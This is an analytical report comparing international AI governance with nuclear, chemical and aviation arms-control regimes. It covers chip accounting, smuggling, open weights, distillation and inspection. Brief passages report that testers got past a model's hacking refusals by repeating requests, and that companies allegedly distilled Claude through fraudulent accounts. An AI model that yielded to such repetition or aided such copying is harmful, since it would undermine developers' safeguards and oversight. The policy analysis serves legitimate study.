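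The figure in Li's title points to another change since 2024. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, much faster than raw computing power. Sastry and colleagues wrote mainly about the compute used for training, but a developer can also get more from a finished model by running more copies of it for longer. A limit on training runs would not cover this, although a chip registry would at least show who had the hardware to do it.

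### Smuggling and Chinese production

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether anyone can keep track of AI chips. The United States restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China in October 2022, and reports of smuggling followed. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged the smuggling before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

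Much of the Senate hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Nvidia is investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates smuggled chips, and Huang said it had found no proof. Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The US Justice Department is also investigating.

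This is strong evidence that sellers cannot keep chips from determined buyers, as Horowitz and Kahn had argued. It is weaker evidence against accountancy, because export law governs the sale and no authority routinely counts the chips after delivery as the IAEA counts fuel. Megaspeed was refusing a supplier, whereas a customer that turned away IAEA inspectors would have put its government in breach of an agreement. China also never consented to the American controls. An agency that both countries had joined would have better access and might face less smuggling, though some members would still try to cheat.

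Chip rental is a harder problem for a registry than chip theft. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Remote use doesn't require smuggling. Even a perfect registry would show each chip in its proper place while a developer in another country trained a model on it, so an agency would also need to know who was renting the chips.

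China is also developing its own supply, including Huawei's Ascend chips, one of the five product families that Epoch AI tracks. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, fewer than the run in the example would need. That estimate is old, and the American controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to expand production. Horowitz and Kahn expect the present concentration to be temporary.

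A second supply chain would badly weaken any attempt to deny chips to China. It would make counting chips more expensive but not impossible, since the IAEA already counts nuclear material from many producers. Inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories as well as TSMC's, and China would have to agree to that.

### Which IAEA tools transfer?

Christina Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of methods. Krawec listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looked for an AI counterpart to each, for both model development and compute. She judged how technically complex each counterpart would be, whether it required international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could start. Many of the IAEA's tools rely on measurements of nuclear material, but several do not. She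 discusses three in detail.

She rates an open-source database as highly feasible. An IAEA system automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity, and analysts check the results by hand. An AI version could gather model releases, patents and shipping records for chips. Researchers could build one without permission from any government or company. It would contain only public information, so it would be more useful for checking declarations than for finding a careful cheat.

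Voluntary reporting rates as moderately feasible. States can give the IAEA more information than their agreements require, such as data on exports of uranium concentrate, and can report more often. AI developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec suggests that they add incidents, outside audits and detailed safety test results, but developers could still leave out anything embarrassing.

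Krawec gives her lowest rating to the physical inventory, the itemised list on which material accountancy depends. For AI, this would be a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, including the chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. She considers the idea sound but rates it low because no international body has the authority to demand the list, not because chips are too hard to count. Her ratings are one researcher's judgements about the short term, and this one would change if states created such a body.

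Cost seems less of an obstacle than authority. Baker's rough calculation in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) put the direct cost of inspecting advanced AI chips at less than ten times that of IAEA verification, and possibly below it.

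## Can software that copies at almost no cost be contained?

An agency that counted every chip would know who could train a large model, but it would learn nothing about copies of existing models. Stealing plutonium leaves a shortfall that an inspector can look for, but copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. A rival can also gain much of a model's ability without the file, by training a new model on the original's answers or by reading published research and waiting for training to become cheaper.

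### Published and stolen weights

The simplest way for a model to spread is for its developer to publish the weights. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Using this index, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months since January. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

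The gap is longer by other measurements. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and estimates the lag at 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers may have trained their models on public questions, intentionally or not.

The lag matters most for dangerous skills such as hacking. In mid-2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and simulated attacks against computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put recent open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

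AISI regards the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models may fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards. The lag could grow again, because two closed models released in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI does not predict whether open models will match them as quickly.

Theft would remove the lag, since the thief would have the closed model itself. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, studied how to protect weights from a range of attackers and concluded that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would need substantial investment right away. An agency could set security standards for developers. This part of nuclear practice transfers fairly well, because a few sites can be guarded whether or not their contents are scarce. But although police have sometimes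 recovered stolen nuclear material, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen file.

### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Anthropic's model Claude without permission. They allegedly had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

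In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), extended the accusation to six companies. They wrote in a joint advisory that the companies got round regional blocks by buying access through a grey market of intermediaries, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They also allege that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of July. If the allegation is right, a closed model's abilities began to pass into an open one within about seven weeks.

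The accusers have a stake in these claims, and the advisory is careless in places. It dates DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the models DeepSeek used. Its claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work is also hard to check, since their own research may explain much of their progress. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

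The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for unusual patterns of use, share intelligence with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Martindale thinks that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that developers will find it harder to prevent copiers from buying other people's conversations with a model. Anyone who sells access to a model also sells examples of what it can do, whereas a household that buys electricity from a nuclear reactor learns nothing about how to build one.

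### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A developer that is willing to wait can train a comparable model instead of copying one, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given standard with less compute, and they publish many of them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the hardware needed to develop each one. A cap of eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server, would have allowed half of them. A limit strict enough to stop frontier training could therefore have little effect on much of the research that reduces the compute needed for training.

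Estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls differ widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about threefold a year, so a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares released models directly and finds reductions of between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but describes this method as unreliable. The threefold figure counts only improvements in pretraining, which may explain part of the difference.

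Either rate would undermine a fixed limit. Suppose that an agreement forbids runs above 10^27 operations, as in the earlier example, and that some dangerous ability needs exactly that much compute on the day the agreement begins. The same ability then becomes cheaper as follows, if a developer trains for a hundred days on H100s:

| Years since agreement | Compute needed (falls 3-fold a year) | Chips | Compute needed (falls 10-fold a year) | Chips |
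|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 330,000 | 10^27 | 330,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 110,000 | 10^26 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 37,000 | 10^25 | 3,300 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 12,000 | 10^24 | 330 |

After three years, the limit is 27 times too high at the slower rate and 1,000 times too high at the faster one. Inspectors might find a site with 12,000 chips, which would still cost about 360 million dollars and draw around 16 megawatts, but they probably would not find one with 330 chips, which would draw less than half a megawatt.

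The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24, a fifth as many. GPT-4 is the one above the threshold, although DeepSeek-V3.2 is much more capable, scoring 146 on Epoch's Capabilities Index to GPT-4's 126.

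However, DeepSeek's figure covers only its own training. If DeepSeek also trained on the answers of American models, as the US agencies allege, part of the saving depended on compute that other companies had used. In that case, a limit that held back the largest training runs would also slow the imitators, because they would have less to imitate.

Running a finished model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* both estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 5- to 10-fold a year. These estimates cover running models, not training them, so they don't directly measure how fast a training limit goes out of date. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI's o4-mini had to generate about 43 million tokens (short fragments of text) in April 2025 to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics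 test. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost.

Over the same period, however, the cost of running the newest models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*. The best AI can therefore remain expensive while the abilities of last year's best models become cheap enough for almost anyone.

### Why blueprints did not yield bombs

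Nuclear secrets leaked too. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the United States was about to test. Soviet designers still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper summary of their research, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi explain the delay partly by tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people cannot fully write down. Riding a bicycle is an example, since no list of instructions would teach a child to do it. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories and concluded that much of the skill of designing a bomb is tacit, and that Soviet and British teams had to recreate it for themselves.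 The Soviet Union, devastated by war, was also delayed by having to produce the plutonium.

Even the Americans underestimated the practical work. The first plan for Los Alamos, described in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore. Its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests failed. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), attributes the failures to inexperience, though the newcomers were also trying unusual designs.

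The same problem affected later buyers of nuclear secrets. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, learned about uranium enrichment while working with the European company Urenco, and in 1982 China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's programme. Khan's network later promised Libya a complete system for making nuclear weapons, but it is unclear who in Libya could have operated it. Dennis concludes that missing know-how makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but does not stop it.

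Chemical weapons followed a similar pattern. German chemists discovered sarin in 1938, and the basic chemistry of nerve agents has been public for decades. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained chemists and a purpose-built factory, but it never produced sarin on the scale it wanted. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 still killed more than a dozen people. The CWC controls the chemicals and the plants rather than trying to keep the chemistry secret, much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium whether or not bomb designs have leaked.

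AI weights differ from a blueprint because the file already contains the developer's skill. Dennis describes a similar case, a laboratory method for copying DNA. At first it worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but manufacturers later built that skill into a machine that anyone could buy. Someone who downloads a model likewise does not need to know how the developer chose the data or kept thousands of chips working together. Having the weights does not teach a thief how to train a better model, so know-how still protects the next one. But the nuclear and chemical regimes could tolerate leaked knowledge because recipients still lacked skill and materials, whereas a leaked model supplies much more of what its recipient needs.

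### Does running a model still require scarce hardware?

A copied model does nothing without chips to run it, but running one copy takes few chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz, a technology investor. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model needs at least 35 chips. These would cost about a million dollars, which most individuals could not afford but a company or a criminal group could. An agency looking for sites with 330,000 chips would not notice a site that small.

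The best open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

Hardware limits a harm more when the harm requires many copies. Monitoring a whole population or running a research institute staffed by AI agents would take many chips, which a registry could help detect. But hacking often needs only one success. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither model completed the attack. GLM-5.2 stalled at around the eleventh step, even though the simulated network had no active defenders. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates,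 at roughly $1,000 each.

### What nobody can recall

AISI points out that a developer permanently loses its means of detecting and stopping misuse when it publishes a model's weights. Users can then remove the safeguards, make further copies and run them where nobody is watching. DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards hardly impeded AISI's own tests. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

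An aviation authority can ground a faulty airliner because every aircraft has a registered owner and needs an airport. An AI agency could not do the same with an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and which has no register of users. Among the older technologies, only pathogens, which also copy themselves, present much the same difficulty. An agency could still test a model before its developer published it, but it would have only one chance to do so.

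Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that after a break-in in July 2026, the AI company analysed the evidence with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor any stolen credentials left its control. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, believes a system that has stopped one attack can repel millions of others. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. As of August, the voluntary American review of new models reportedly did not cover open ones.

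### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to contain software before. Until the 1990s it classed strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can recover it, as a munition, and companies could generally export only weak versions. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for three years before dropping the case. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned in a printed copy of a newer version. By 2000, when the government lifted most of the controls, foreign companies were selling strong encryption and online shops depended on it. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using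 the weak export versions.

The episode is a good guide to what would happen if governments tried to restrict published AI methods, which also fit in a book and which foreign researchers can work out independently. It is a weaker guide to restricting model weights, because one programmer could write PGP, but a frontier model requires an enormous training run and its weights would fill hundreds of millions of printed pages. The developer can therefore decide whether to release the weights, whereas no government could take back the mathematics of encryption once it was public. In January 2025 the Biden administration required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

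## Does it matter that companies rather than states build frontier AI?

The licensing rule that the Trump administration scrapped would have bound American companies directly under US law, but an international agreement binds only the governments that join it. Critics of the nuclear model therefore argue that an AI treaty would address the wrong parties, since a handful of private firms own the technology.

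Companies build most notable AI models. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable models built by firms in 2023 and two by governments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts industry's share of the notable models of 2025 at more than 90%. Klyman and Piliero add that governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or know-how, so firms have the means to look for loopholes in any restriction.

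The companies also have unusual access to governments. At the June 2026 summit in Evian, France, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral met with the G7 leaders. Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, and Altman warned governments, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the proposal if governments and civil society help write the standards and governments can enforce them.

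### Companies under the nuclear and aviation regimes

Governments owned nuclear technology outright only briefly. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government ownership of fissile material and the plants that made it, although companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide had built or run many of them under contract. In 1954 Congress let private firms build and operate reactors under a federal licence, and ten years later it let them own the fuel. By the 1970s, when the IAEA began to apply full safeguards under the NPT, electricity companies ran reactors in several countries, including West Germany and Japan, whose industries worried that inspectors would steal their secrets. The IAEA applies safeguards to such firms through agreements with their governments.

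Nuclear weapons remained a government business, so a government could stop making warheads by ending a contract. AI companies sell to the public and could continue without government contracts, so a government would need a law to stop them.

Aviation works through national law too. ICAO has no authority over Boeing or Lufthansa. An airline needs an operating certificate from its own state, and a manufacturer's home state certifies its designs. Other states accept these certificates if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty goes further and makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar rule for AI, which would give governments a reason to restrain their own developers.

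Private bodies can do some safety oversight if a regulator backs them. *AI and Global Security* (2026) cites American aviation, where non-government organisations help keep flying safe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules. American nuclear utilities set up their own institute after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and its teams inspect members' plants, as does the federal regulator.

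### A treaty written for a private industry

The CWC is the best test of the objection, because its negotiators knew that inspectors would have to enter private plants. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, a state can make chemical weapons with ordinary commercial equipment, and nearly all the ingredients have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, becomes mustard agent in a single chemical step. The United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants at the time.

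The system reaches companies in four steps:

1. Each member state passes the necessary law and sets up a national authority to run the system.
2. Companies tell the national authority which relevant chemicals they made or used in the past year and what they expect to do in the next. The authority sends these declarations to the OPCW. Britain's authority contacts about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), and must report the past year's activity within 90 days of the year's end.
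3. The OPCW chooses plants to inspect and gives between one and five days' notice.
4. Inspectors check that the plant matches its declaration. They sometimes take samples, as they did at one British plant in 2025.

The rules are stricter for more dangerous chemicals. The table combines the Office of Technology Assessment's account of the terms with the number of inspections in 2025 from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

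| Chemicals | Companies declare yearly production above | Notice of inspection | Longest routine visit | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (such as sarin) | 100 g | 24 hours | Agreed for each site | 11 |
| Schedule 2 (such as thiodiglycol) | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 (such as phosgene) | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
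| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

Nearly two-thirds of the 200 visits went to plants in the last row, which make no listed chemical in large amounts but might be able to switch to making weapons. The OPCW carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 states between 1997 and August 2025, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

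Inspectors are unlikely to visit any one plant in a given year. In Britain, 66 organisations declared large-scale production of these other organic chemicals in 2025, and inspectors visited three sites. The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, but its director-general warned in March that it might not complete the 2026 programme because of poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in some member states. An AI agency that covered only frontier developers would have far fewer companies to watch, so it could visit each of them often.

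The worst failure of the Chemical Weapons Convention involved a government, Syria, whose armed forces used chemical weapons after the country joined. By March 2026 the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 issues it had found in Syria's declarations. For private industry, the convention has relied on governments that are able and willing to pass laws binding their companies. The United States and China are both able to do this for their AI developers, but it is unclear whether they are willing. The US executive order of June 2026, for example, rules out mandatory licensing.

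### How the OPCW protects trade secrets

Chemical companies worried most about industrial espionage, because inspection teams include people from rival countries. The treaty therefore limits what inspectors can see. A company can cover sensitive equipment, and its government can agree with the OPCW on how inspectors will behave at a particular site. States can also refuse individual inspectors in advance. When inspectors analyse a sample, their software can hide every result except a match with a chemical relevant to the treaty.

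The OPCW also has a confidentiality policy for the information it takes away, and a commission that deals with disputes over breaches. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes the policy as essential because verification is so intrusive. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that inspections might add only slightly to the threat of espionage, since spies had many other ways to steal the same secrets.

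### Why the chemical industry cooperated

American chemical companies had not always favoured a ban. Some made chemical weapons during the First World War and lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. During the Vietnam War, public anger about napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their image.

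In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American chemical production capacity, began supporting a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes this to self-interest. The companies no longer made them, so a ban would cost them no sales. They expected a better treaty if they helped to write it, and they knew that opposing one would look terrible.

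The industry then worked directly with the negotiators. In September 1989 a conference in Canberra brought diplomats together with representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. Afterwards an international industry group met regularly in Geneva, where its experts helped shape the procedures for inspecting plants.

In June 1991, US chemical companies asked for the draft Chemical Weapons Convention to allow random inspections of any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. The draft concentrated on plants that made dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The companies wanted to share the burden more evenly and make cheating riskier. Negotiators widened the system, though by less than the companies had proposed. The US government had at first liked the idea, but it grew worried about exposing sensitive military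 sites to routine inspection, and on this point it accepted less scrutiny than the companies did.

The treaty also gave companies a commercial reason to want their governments to join, because members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The Indian defence institute IDSA (2012) considered the support of the chemical industry and civil society critical to many countries' ratification. Chemical companies and national authorities still meet every year, according to the OPCW (2019).

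AI companies have some of the same motives. At Evian, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", and a company that sells worldwide benefits from uniform rules. But the chemical industry gave up a product it had already stopped making, whereas a limit on frontier models would restrict AI companies' main product. Their support for common standards is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a cap on training.

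### Where AI companies are harder to govern

Regulators usually know less than the companies they oversee. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The gap is probably wider in AI, because developers keep basic technical facts private. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training data size or training duration of several of their largest models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), 80 of the 95 most notable models released in 2025 came without their training code. It also reports that the AI industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI has tripled since 2017, while the presence of neutral academics has fallen sharply. An agency could demand technical information, much as the OPCW demands production figures, but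 it would have to compete with the companies to hire staff who could evaluate it.

Decisions about releasing a model can also rest with very few people. Gibbons compares this concentration of power to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have proposed laws to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. American law does not require an AI company to get official approval before releasing a model.

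Shareholders may have less control over a frontier AI company than over an ordinary one. Anthropic, for example, created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to choose directors who will weigh its public mission as well as its profits. Outside investors therefore have less say over who runs the company, and over what it releases as a result.

This concentration has the advantage, for an agency, of making clear who is responsible. ICAO's safety standards already require airlines to name an accountable executive, and governments could ask the same of AI developers.

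Some people expect governments to take over frontier AI from companies. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would end up running it, because "you can't have random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button". A takeover would remove the objection that treaties cannot bind companies, but it would probably make inspection harder. A government running its own frontier project would have strong reasons to keep inspectors out, as the five recognised nuclear powers do with their weapons programmes. A private laboratory with paying customers is more like the civilian plants that states do open to inspectors.

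AI companies can also sell a model worldwide over the internet from one country, so the people it harms may live under a government with no power to inspect the developer. That government still has some influence, because it can close its market. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer models in Europe wherever they are based. Brookings points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards can be blacklisted, which damages their standing in financial markets. Similar pressure could work on AI companies that need foreign customers, much as the threat of losing access to airports works on airlines. It would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, or about a developer that kept its best model for its own use.

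The most serious difference is that inspecting AI is more likely to expose trade secrets. An OPCW inspector mainly needs to know whether a plant is making something it should not, and can often find out without learning how the company makes its products. An AI inspector might need the training records, the code or access to the weights, which are the secrets themselves. Stolen weights are also easier to exploit than a stolen chemical process, because the thief already has the finished product and does not need to build a plant.

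According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the United States rejected a proposed system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it feared the system would expose proprietary information. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues expect the openness governments accept for AI to depend on how dangerous they think it is.

Some of the OPCW's methods could still help. Inspectors could work on the company's premises and computers, under an agreement for each site, and leave with their conclusions but no copies of the files. However, an AI developer may have to show inspectors what it most wants to hide, whereas a chemical company can cover a machine unrelated to the inspection.

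## Can inspectors tell civilian AI from military AI?

Even with access to a company's data centre, an inspector checking for breaches of a ban on military work must be able to recognise that work. Critics of using the older regimes as a template for AI doubt that anyone could, because the same model on the same chips can serve a school or an air force.

### Why one model can do both

Economists call a technology "general-purpose" if it spreads through most of the economy, keeps getting better and cheaper, and makes other inventions possible. The steam engine and the digital computer are the usual examples. Frontier models fit the description because of how developers train them. A network that learns to predict all kinds of text picks up programming, geography, arithmetic and how teachers explain things in a single set of weights. Users then choose the task by describing it in ordinary language.

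A relief agency might ask a model to read thousands of storm damage reports, find each building on a map, discard reports that contradict the satellite images, and rank the sites by urgency. An air force planning strikes needs a model to do the same kinds of tasks. The two operators give the model different instructions and documents and connect it to different software, but the weights are identical and could also be used to tutor a child in algebra.

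Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that AI is not a weapon. They point out that even armed forces can use it for work that involves no weapon, such as helping staff make decisions. Hatz finds that scholars tend to avoid calling the whole AI competition an arms race, though they accept that it could include one in military applications.

### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states managed to limit some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the outcome depends partly on two properties of the technology.

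Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It is high when the military and civilian versions look different, builders develop and deploy them differently, and converting one into the other takes a long time. When it is low, inspectors need more access to catch cheating.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. When it is high, an inspector checking one thing will probably see secrets about many others, so governments resist giving access.

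Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 arms technologies on both properties. They split some into periods because the technology changed, which gave 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970. States agreed limits with little difficulty over dual use. | Warships, aircraft, artillery. States often agreed limits, but with restricted inspections or none. |
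| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons. States agreed limits and could accept intrusive inspections. | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites after 1970. States agreed almost no limits. |

Long-range rockets show how arms control can become easier when military and civilian technology are easy to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the two sides kept missiles in underground silos and launched spacecraft from well-known pads above ground. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles.

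Satellites became harder to tell apart by purpose. The early ones did a few simple jobs, and American analysts could distinguish them. By the late 1970s, armed forces and companies both depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much.

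Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone", along with satellites and cyber weapons. They expect any sign of military purpose to lie deep inside the software, and they expect governments to refuse inspectors the access needed to find it, because the same algorithms will run in many other weapons and products.

The theory explains the record well, but its forecast for AI is less secure. Only five of the 29 cases fall in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that merely improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, partly because states had little to gain from limiting them. AI would probably fall under that exclusion, so the forecast extends a pattern found among weapons to a technology that mostly isn't one. If governments came to fear AI itself, they might accept more intrusion than they did for satellites.

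### How close reactor fuel is to a bomb

Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, as uranium enrichment shows. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Typical reactor fuel, at 4.5% uranium-235, contains about 21. Weapons-grade uranium, at about 90%, contains one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235. Enriching uranium for a power station therefore removes most of the uranium-238 that would have to be removed for a weapon.

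Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). If a plant splits F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, and f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in each, then:

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

Suppose a state wants 27.8 kg of 90% uranium. This contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the IAEA's significant quantity. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, the formula gives these figures:

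| Enrichment reached | Uranium at that level | Work done so far | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 4.5% (reactor fuel) | 593 kg | 3,700 SWU | 69% |
| 20% | 126 kg | 4,850 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,230 SWU | 98% |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | 28 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100% |

Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A plant that supplies one large reactor makes about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, which takes roughly 125,000 separative work units (SWU). The same centrifuges could instead make enough weapons-grade uranium for about 23 bombs a year.

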